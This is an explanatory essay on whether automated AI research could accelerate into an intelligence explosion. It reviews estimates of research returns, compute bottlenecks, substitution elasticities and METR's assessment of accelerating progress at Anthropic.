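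Todd had considered the first possibility in the spring, when Mythos Preview appeared to deliver six months of progress in two. He thought that Anthropic might have caught up, or might have increased its training computation by an amount it could not repeat. METR's later study is stronger evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. This does not rule out Tadepalli's suspicion, which concerned the computing power used for experiments. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

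Cotra notes that the redacted passages include METR's reasons for naming AI as the main cause. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so the full evidence might not settle the matter even for people who could read it. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

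If the speed really did double, one change of slope followed by twelve months of noisy scores fits two explanations. The doubling could have been a single step, for instance because AI took over most of the programming, and growth would then continue along a steeper straight line on the index. Or each gain might be causing the next, in which case the line will keep getting steeper.

The assessment also does not rule out a nearby ceiling. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But when a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its proportional growth rate has fallen by only 10 percent, which is too small a change to detect in an estimate that ranges from 1.5 to 2.8.

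Totals can also accelerate when none of their parts do. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. As the faster company becomes a larger share of the total, the total's growth rate rises towards 10-fold and then levels off. Measured progress in the best available model can likewise speed up when a faster-improving company takes the lead, even if no company is improving faster than before.

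### How long an observer would have to wait

Li and colleagues calculate how much evidence an ideal observer would need to tell accelerating research from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments and each multiplies software efficiency, A, by 1 + h. Under steady growth, the average wait between improvements stays the same. If research accelerates, each improvement makes the next arrive sooner, because the arrival rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Every improvement then raises the logarithm of the rate by

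ℓ = (λ − β)·log(1 + h)

The observer knows the starting rate and the size of ℓ, and only has to decide whether the acceleration is happening. For small ℓ, the number of improvements needed is about

n = (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

where z is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5 percent chance of error in either direction. The power of −2/3 reflects the way evidence builds up. The two hypotheses predict almost the same waits at first and very different ones later, so late observations count for much more than early ones.

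Li and colleagues illustrate their model with λ − β = 0.39, one published estimate, and a starting growth rate equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months. With those values, the formula gives roughly the following:

| Each improvement raises A by | Improvements needed | Growth in A by then | Average wait | Average date of infinity in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 3.6-fold | 7 months | month 17 |
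| 5% | 45 | 9-fold | 10 months | month 17 |
| 10% | 29 | 16-fold | 11 months | month 17 |
| 100% | 8 | 256-fold | 17 months | month 19 |

An observer can detect the acceleration sooner from many small improvements than from a few large ones, because chance delays average out. If progress comes in doublings, even the ideal observer becomes confident only about two months before the average date at which the model reaches infinity. A weaker feedback loop takes longer to detect but also leaves more time before that date. With λ − β at 0.1 and improvements of 5 percent, the observer needs 111 improvements, which take about 27 months, while the smooth formula diverges after about 65 months.

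Detecting the acceleration would not be enough to predict precisely when it will end. If every improvement doubles A and λ − β is 0.39, the remaining time averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and in nine cases out of ten it is between 2.1 and 7.1 times that doubling time. This range is 10 to 32 months if the doubling time is 4.5 months, and 2 to 7 months if it is one month. Even for someone who knows every parameter, the range shrinks in months but stays just as wide relative to the time left.

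Real observers have much less information than the ideal one. They see model releases, which each bundle many improvements, and they have to estimate the starting rate from the same record. METR had twelve months of scores from after the apparent change of pace at Anthropic, about as long as the ideal observer needs when each improvement adds 10 percent.

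## How much harder do new ideas become to find?

Most estimates of r, the returns to research, come from historical data. Researchers count how many times a technology's performance doubled over some period and divide by the number of times the effort to improve it doubled. If software became 8 times as efficient (three doublings) while the number of researchers quadrupled (two doublings), r is 1.5. Fully automated research on a fixed supply of chips would then accelerate, because r is above 1. Measuring effort by this year's researchers or by all the work done so far gives about the same r, because both double equally often when effort grows exponentially.

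### Chips, crops and medicines

The best-known historical evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They define research productivity as the percentage growth that each researcher produces:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a college graduate. A company that spends $10 million a year when graduates earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if much of the money paid for laboratories. For cancer and heart disease, the paper counts scientific publications instead and compares them with the fall in death rates.

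The density of computer chips kept doubling as Moore's law predicted, but this came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Drug companies' research effort grew ninefold after 1970, while the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States showed little trend. Approvals per researcher fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving a fivefold fall by 2014. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, has not grown any faster. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity in the economy halves about every 13 years.

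That figure depends somewhat on the wage series. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, and the wage of an equally able graduate would then have risen faster than the data show. In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with wages that grow 1 percentage point faster each year. Research productivity in the economy then falls by 4.1 percent a year, which means a halving about every 17 years. Here are some of the results with that adjustment. The last column assumes no duplication of work (λ = 1), so that r is 1/β:

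| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Corn, with research on crop protection | 1969–2009 | −5.2% | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −2.4% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
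| Cotton, with research on crop protection | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 | no diminishing returns |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, yet r is more than ten times as high for chips. Over those 43 years, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of researchers. The feedback loop depends on how far the technology advances for each doubling of effort, so r can be far above 1 even when research productivity falls steeply.

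The results in the cotton rows depend heavily on which research is counted. Including work on pests and weeds along with work on seeds turns a decline into a rise. Estimates for AI have the same problem, because nobody knows exactly whose work improved the software.

### What economists dispute

According to the OECD, the dispute over these findings is mainly about how to measure research productivity. Bloom and colleagues count ideas as harder to find whenever a fixed number of researchers can't sustain the same percentage growth. By that measure, if a fixed team of breeders adds two bushels of corn per acre every year, ideas are getting harder to find, because the same yearly gain is a smaller percentage of a rising yield.

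Progress in automated research should be measured in percentages, because doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. The breeders' record is less discouraging than it looks, because in the Jones equation β is 1 when a fixed team makes the same absolute gain each year. If nobody duplicates anyone's work, r is then also 1, and automated research would grow exponentially.

Part of the measured decline in research productivity may be due to a change in who does research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because far more people went to college. They infer ability from earnings. People who left research for other graduate jobs had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession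 are less able than average.

This drag would end once research stopped taking a growing share of the workforce. Removing it makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. In the Jones model, long-run growth is proportional to r, so the same correction would raise the r of 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy to about 0.6, still below 1. Copies of an AI model don't create this drag, since the millionth copy is as able as the first.

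In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) used 45 years of data on the patents of all US firms to examine separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. Patents per unit of research rose, but firms' growth, after accounting for growth in their patents, declined. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports a compatible result for manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. Returns to research rose sharply, but new ideas probably also made rivals' technologies obsolete sooner.

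*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, by the think tank EIG, argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy needs more researchers, human or artificial. If the obstacle lies between ideas and growth, adding many AI researchers would help less. Patents are a loose measure of ideas, because a company can file two patents on work it would once have put into one. Still, an AI company can use an efficiency gain in its own next model without winning customers from rivals. So if Fort and colleagues are right, the low r of the whole economy is a poor guide to AI research.

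### Estimates for software

The best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test every proposed change and estimate how many Elo points each new version gains. Epoch AI converted those points into the extra computing time that would have strengthened the old version by the same amount, and used the number of tests as its measure of research effort. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.54 to 1.12. That range is consistent with either a slowdown or a mild acceleration.

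For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress over several years. It started with broad assumptions about λ and β and updated them using that rate, measuring effort by the number of publishing authors. All four median estimates were above 1, but none significantly. A single data point also can't show whether the Jones equation fits the field at all, so Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight.

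Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, later counted papers and added language models. Their central estimate for language models was higher than for image recognition or reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and the whole 90 percent interval was above 1. Their separate estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing power was much lower.

Eth and Davidson also estimate r for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms became about 28 percent more efficient per year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, so r is around 4. They urge great caution about this number. Nearly half of the families had hardly improved over several decades, and for those r must be close to zero.

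For AI itself, Eth and Davidson start from the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 and adjust it. Better training methods multiply with gains from other sources, such as better prompts or programs that run faster, which could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. That is how they reach their range of 1 to 4, before lowering it to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. When Davidson chose 1.2 as the middle value for his simulation with Houlden, he put a number on each step:

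| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning after training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No larger scales of hardware with their own easy discoveries | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
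| Returns shrink before AI takes over the research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Some data support the factor of 9/16. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found a doubling every 16 months. The factor of 2 is a compromise between 1.7, suggested by small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, suggested by studies of human productivity. The other adjustments are based on judgement. If only the factor of 2 were removed, r would be about 0.85 before the last deduction, and the model would predict a slowdown.

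Side by side, the estimates look like this:

| Field | Measure of effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, Bloom and colleagues | Research spending divided by wages | 0.32 | 0.25 in Epoch AI's replication |
| Computer chess, Epoch AI | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.54 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming (dividing limited resources in the best way) | Authors | 1.1 | includes values below 1 |
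| Image recognition | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 | includes values below 1 |
| SAT solvers (finding values that make a logical formula true) | Authors | 3.5 | includes values below 1 |
| Algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson | Programmers and graduates | about 4 | very uncertain |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | 0.32 if computing power is fixed |
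| AI software on fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson | Adjusted from image recognition | | 0.5 to 2 |

Software seems to have much higher returns than the economy as a whole, but it is unclear whether they exceed 1. The interval for image recognition alone includes values below 1, where growth fizzles, and values above 1, where it explodes. The rows also measure different things. The image-recognition figure is for the computing power needed to train a system, and the reinforcement-learning figure is for how much practice a system needs. The feedback loop depends on how much research a given stock of chips can do, which neither measures directly.

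### People or computing power?

The estimate for OpenAI depends strongly on whether effort is measured by staff or by spending on computing power. Ho and Whitfill estimate that software efficiency grows about 3-fold a year. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. As continuous annual rates, these are about 1.1 for software efficiency, 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for spending on computing power.

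If staff produced all the progress, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, and automated research would speed up. But Ho and Whitfill assume that computing power contributes about two thirds of research input and people one third. The calculation then becomes

r = 1.1 / (0.67 · 1.3 + 0.33 · 0.85) ≈ 0.96

which is almost exactly the threshold. And if AI systems multiply while the computing power for experiments stays fixed, the extra labour contributes only through its one-third share. The value that matters for the feedback loop falls to a third of 0.96, or 0.32. The same correction would push all of Ho and Whitfill's other estimates below 1 too.

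The same record therefore gives an r of 1.3, 0.96 or 0.32. Staff and computing power both grew rapidly, so we can't tell from their growth rates how much each contributed. Ho and Whitfill based the two-thirds share on a guess at how AI companies divide their research budgets. Budget shares are a good guide only if companies spend on each input in proportion to what it adds. The correction also assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a lack of computing power. If it can't, the loop stalls no matter how high r is.

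Eth and Davidson accept that this is an open question, and suggest investigating whether past advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, depended on rising computing power. They say research could shift towards methods that need few large experiments, such as prompting, fine-tuning and better scaffolds, though they are unsure exactly how the field would change. Davidson also notes that more computing power did not let companies run more experiments at the scale of their largest models, because those models grew as well. If the largest experiments matter most, past progress happened without an increase in their number. This partly answers the concern about a cut by a factor of three, but not if each experiment had to grow for researchers to learn anything new.

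### Who counts as a researcher

A count of researchers or papers can also miss useful ideas from outside the group counted. For example, language models use residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a neural network. These came largely from work on image recognition, which a count of papers on language would leave out. But counting every paper on images would include a lot of research that never helped language models. Similarly, OpenAI's staff count excludes the academics whose ideas the company uses. Ho and Whitfill think including academia would raise r, because staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies.

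The fall in ability that Ekerdt and Wu describe could also happen at AI companies, since a company that more than doubles its staff every year may have to accept weaker candidates. Effective effort would then grow less than headcount, and an estimate of r based on headcount would be too low. AI assistance makes the estimate too high, because people who work with AI agents get more done than they did in 2022 and headcount doesn't include that gain. This error grows as AI does more of the work, so an estimate from 2026 staff numbers would mean little without a measure of AI labour.

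Progress is also hard to measure. The estimates for language models assume that software improved at a constant rate, but Ho and Whitfill think reasoning models may have sped up that improvement. It is also unclear how many extra researchers a gain in intelligence is worth. If one model can meaningfully be called twice as intelligent as another, it could be worth far more than two copies of the other, which would raise r. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

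### Past and future improvements

Even a precise estimate of r for the past decade would come from a period when the number of human researchers grew a few-fold a year at most. Jones designed his equation for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, research labour would grow by powers of ten within a few years, and Ho and Whitfill would not be surprised if the equation failed badly with growth that fast.

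Earlier estimates have put λ above 1, which is a sign of trouble. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, as if they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic and hope that the ratio λ/β is still about right, even though the data can't determine the two exponents separately.

The equation also sets no limit on how much work people can do in parallel, so with enough researchers, it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, would have to wait for experiments to finish. They describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of software limits the progress that additional researchers can add. This alternative avoids the absurd result but is harder to estimate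 from data.

Returns must also fall to zero at the limits of software, so r depends on how far software still is from those limits when AI takes over the research. Eth and Davidson conclude that the sooner this happens, the more likely r is to be above 1. Davidson's deduction of 0.5 allowed for progress until about 2030. If full automation comes in 2027, as in several of the November 2026 forecasts, the deduction should arguably be smaller. But the deduction depends on how much software has improved by then, and faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner.

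### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill believe that researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and historical data and would now learn more from experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each one improves the software. This would remove the main flaw in the historical record, which is that computing power was not assigned at random.

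The reverse experiment would vary the number of researchers and hold computing power fixed. Suppose duplication is negligible and some teams get four times as many people as others. If progress depends only on people, the larger teams will progress four times as fast. If computing power contributes two thirds, they will progress only about 1.6 times as fast (4^(1/3)). Even a rough trial could distinguish those two results. AI agents make such a trial easier, because a company can start many identical teams from the same code on the same day.

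A short trial would measure what extra labour adds at one level of software, but not β, the rate at which further improvements get harder. To estimate β, the teams would have to continue through several doublings. This is feasible with small models. Competitors in the public contest to train a small language model quickly have achieved five doublings in about two years. The contest already resembles half of the experiment, because it fixes the task and the machine for the final run. However, entrants join when they like and use as much computing power as they like on test runs, so the results can't separate the effect of labour from that of computing power. Organisers could separate the two by assigning both at random.

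Ho and Whitfill also propose retraining old and new algorithms on the same data to find out how much of the progress in software came from better data. If most of it did, they would consider an explosion less likely, although AI systems might learn to produce better data themselves. They also suggest testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If the improvements do, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments, and a shortage of computing power would matter less. But testing this at the scale of the leading models requires a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

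## Do computing power and human work hold automated research back?

A research programme can slow down while plenty of good ideas remain, because finding them takes more than one input. Suppose a researcher spends two weeks on each paper, one on programming and one on other work, such as choosing the question and judging the results. If AI does the programming instantly, she finishes a paper every week, and further improvements in the AI's programming can't make her any faster.

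Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share s of the work, a times as fast as a person, then

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

| Share of the work that AI does | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, giving it a larger share of the work speeds up research more than making it even faster. If AI does 90 percent of the work at 100 times human speed and humans do the rest, research as a whole goes 9.2 times as fast as with humans alone. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise that to 10 times, while having it do 99 percent of the work at the same speed as before would raise it to 50 times.

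A shortage of computing power or human work limits the speed of research, not the level that technology can reach. In the Jones equation, research stuck at ten times the human pace behaves like a large team of fixed size, whose progress slows but never stops. On a logarithmic chart, an acceleration that hits this limit can look like an S-curve, although it has no ceiling. More of the scarce input would speed up research again, but it would not help at a true ceiling.

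### How far one input can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that research needs its inputs in fixed proportions. In practice, more of one input can partly make up for a lack of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when the proportions are fixed. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of one input limits output no matter how much there is of the other, though the limit gets higher as σ rises. If σ is 1 or higher, adding more of the other input can raise output without limit.

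Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies this to research in general. (He is not the Charles Jones of the Jones equation.) He cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technological fields that σ is typically about 0.5. At that value, infinitely good AI that takes over half of an all-human research process makes it four times as fast, rather than twice, if people move to the remaining tasks. In his main example, machines already account for a third of research spending. AI then has to take over about half of the tasks people still do to speed up research tenfold, no matter how intelligent it is.

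The estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, not between people and machines, so they are indirect evidence about AI. Benjamin Jones also argues from experience. His computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. But he thinks superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research consists partly of thinking, but it also depends on experiments.

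### From faster coding to faster research

Programming is the part of AI research that companies have automated furthest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic that show engineers merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This increase allows a rough estimate of how much research sped up, though research did not become eight times as fast.

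Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, AI has sped up only the coding, and they now write eight times as much code. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they could use at most twice as much code as before and would have no reason to write that much. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, is 1, a researcher's output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, so it rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Other values of σ give similar gains as long as researchers divide their time sensibly: 2.7-fold at σ = 0.5 and 2.9-fold at σ = 2. The speed-up in coding needed to produce eight times as much code varies more. It is about 23-fold at σ = 0.5, where extra code adds little and researchers spend less time on it, and about fivefold at σ = 2, where they spend more time on it.

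The calculation's weak point is that it measures output in lines of code. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same function, real output has only quadrupled and the gain drops to 2-fold. If half of the remaining code is so marginal that nobody would have written it by hand, the gain is closer to 1.4-fold. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out AI's help with reading, planning and analysis.

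Even a correct figure for how much more researchers get done would overstate how much research speeds up, because experiments also need chips. Ho and Whitfill assumed that people contribute about a third of research input. On that assumption, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done make research only 1.4 times as fast. If people contribute half, research becomes 1.7 times as fast.

### Why an explosion needs two kinds of progress

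In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could accelerate by itself while people still do some of the research. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research work AI gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. He sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at σ = 0.61, which means that they can only partly replace each other.

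A hypothetical company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI equal to 2,000 more. If AI can do half of the tasks and only its efficiency improves, the other half becomes the bottleneck. Even with unlimited AI labour, the company would achieve no more than about 5,900 researchers could without AI. If only capability improves, AI can take over more and more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the company never has more than the equivalent of 3,000 researchers. A lasting acceleration therefore needs both kinds of progress, and the slower one limits how fast research can accelerate.

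Each kind must also meet the same condition as r. When cumulative research effort doubles, the work that AI gets from a chip and the limit that the human tasks impose (5,900 researchers in the example) must both more than double. Tadepalli calls the number of times each one doubles its returns, so both returns must exceed 1.

He estimates efficiency returns with much the same method others have used to estimate r. The computing power needed for a given task has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. These equal continuous annual rates of 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07.

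Capability is harder, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead, and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. From the time that people needed for METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to humans. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, but part of that came from larger training runs, so he credits software with 46 percent of the growth. The returns are then

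(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 with unrounded inputs. Here 1.93 is the horizon's yearly growth, and 1.31 converts that growth into the rate at which the human share of the work shrinks.

All six inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times:

| | Central estimate | Median of the simulations | 95% interval | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
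| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Progress explodes in 49 percent of the simulations. Only efficiency is too slow in 37 percent, only capability in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. The median for capability is well below the central estimate because the central values of σ and the conversion factor are high within their ranges. The conversion factor is also fragile, since it depends on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli includes tasks of one to four hours, the factor drops from 1.31 to 0.52. Capability returns then fall to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold.

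Of the six inputs, the rate of efficiency progress matters most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress explodes, while knowing all five others would remove 24 percent. Progress explodes in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli averages four estimates of this rate. Three are between about 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, which includes only improvements that work equally well at every scale of computing power, is 9 percent a year. Using only the highest estimate would give efficiency returns of about 1.4, and using only the lowest would give 0.1.

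The 49 percent describes ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he says it is not the probability of an explosion. Some of the growth rates also come from different years. The model treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only a gain in efficiency, although other forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion. AI never takes over all the research in the model, so the model can't describe what would happen after that. The most serious omission is the computing power needed for experiments, since chips in the model only run AI researchers.

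### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can stand in for that computing power. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If companies choose their inputs to keep costs down, σ shows up in how they respond to prices:

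ln(computing power / researchers) = σ · ln(wage / price of computing power) + constant

σ is 1 if companies use twice as much computing power per researcher when its price halves relative to wages. Companies increased their use much more than proportionally, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This suggests that researchers can easily replace computing power, and that a fixed stock of chips would not stop an explosion.

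Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Computing power became much cheaper, but the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of one full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. If people could replace such experiments, companies should have shifted their spending towards people, but the share spent on wages fell. With this change, the estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

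In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ (how easily research labor can substitute for computing power) is below 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case even a human team of fixed size would speed up, which they find fairly implausible. Whether computing power holds automated research back depends on whether researchers need experiments close to full scale.

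The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments, so the second estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. A wrong ratio would matter only if the error varied between companies or years, and nobody knows whether it did.

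The first estimate is also uncertain. It dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below 1, where a limit exists.

### How high the limit might be

A limit that research never reaches would make little difference. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how fast software progress could become with today's chips and unlimited AI labour, if the two inputs have equal weight:

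| σ | Maximum speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |

At σ = 0.5, research can become at most twice as fast, compared with four times in Benjamin Jones's model. The limit is lower because people can move to the remaining tasks, but a fixed stock of chips doesn't grow. By the same formula, Whitfill and Wu's σ of 0.89 would allow research to become roughly 300 times as fast. That is still a bottleneck, but before it mattered, a company could make as much progress in a couple of months as it would in decades at today's pace.

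Economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87. Forethought expects a higher value for AI research, between 0.83 and 1. The industrial estimates come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment varied about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And AI researchers can test ideas on small models and choose their experiments better, while manufacturers can't learn much from building miniature versions of their products.

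Software progress also kept its pace over the past decade, even though full-scale experiments became scarcer. Still, Forethought gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. The note presents the expected range for σ as a best guess, based mostly on judgement about what unlimited AI labour could do.

The best evidence against relying on small experiments comes from the same study that gave Tadepalli his lowest figure for efficiency. The study retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Tests on small models would have missed much of the value of these changes, and a company whose supply of chips stopped growing might get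 little from the next such idea. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply, they would have reason to look for other methods.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues also describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. They want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI workers. Those figures would replace the weakest numbers in all of these estimates.

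### How much each new model has to help

Researchers can test the loop without knowing σ by estimating how much each improvement in AI adds to the research that produces the next one. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assume that software efficiency has historically doubled with each doubling of research effort, so the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again. For that to happen, each point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

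Productivity gains so far fall short of the threshold. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated it. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost 12-fold gain over the same 16 points.

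But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the gain was 17 percent a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the returns to research. It is 12 percent a point if they are 1.3 and 31 percent if they are 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself but was getting stronger. They published in September 2026, two months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

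Passing the threshold once would not guarantee a lasting acceleration. Suppose two processes use equal amounts of computing power in training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that process to zero, the total only halves. Progress speeds up briefly, then levels off until somebody improves the other process. Unlike a limit on speed, this temporarily caps software efficiency. A process can also be near a limit of its own. If a program already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, using the chip better can at most double the program's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

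### When the supply of chips grows

Most of these calculations hold hardware fixed, but the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. More capable AI also brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, both this economic loop and advances in chip design can strengthen the software loop.

However, companies need the new chips both to run AI researchers and to test ideas. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies will have to decide how many AI researchers to run, since each one leaves less computing power for experiments.

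If experiments are the bottleneck, research effort can grow only about as fast as the supply of chips that run them. With returns to research near 1, software efficiency would then grow roughly 3.3-fold a year, close to its recent pace. A strict shortage of computing power would therefore limit automated research to steady exponential growth, but wouldn't make it level off as long as the chip supply kept growing at that rate. Growth in the chip supply depends on electricity, capital and public consent, and local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If the chip supply grew by only 30 percent a year, software progress would eventually slow to about the same rate, even if AI researchers had many more ideas to test.

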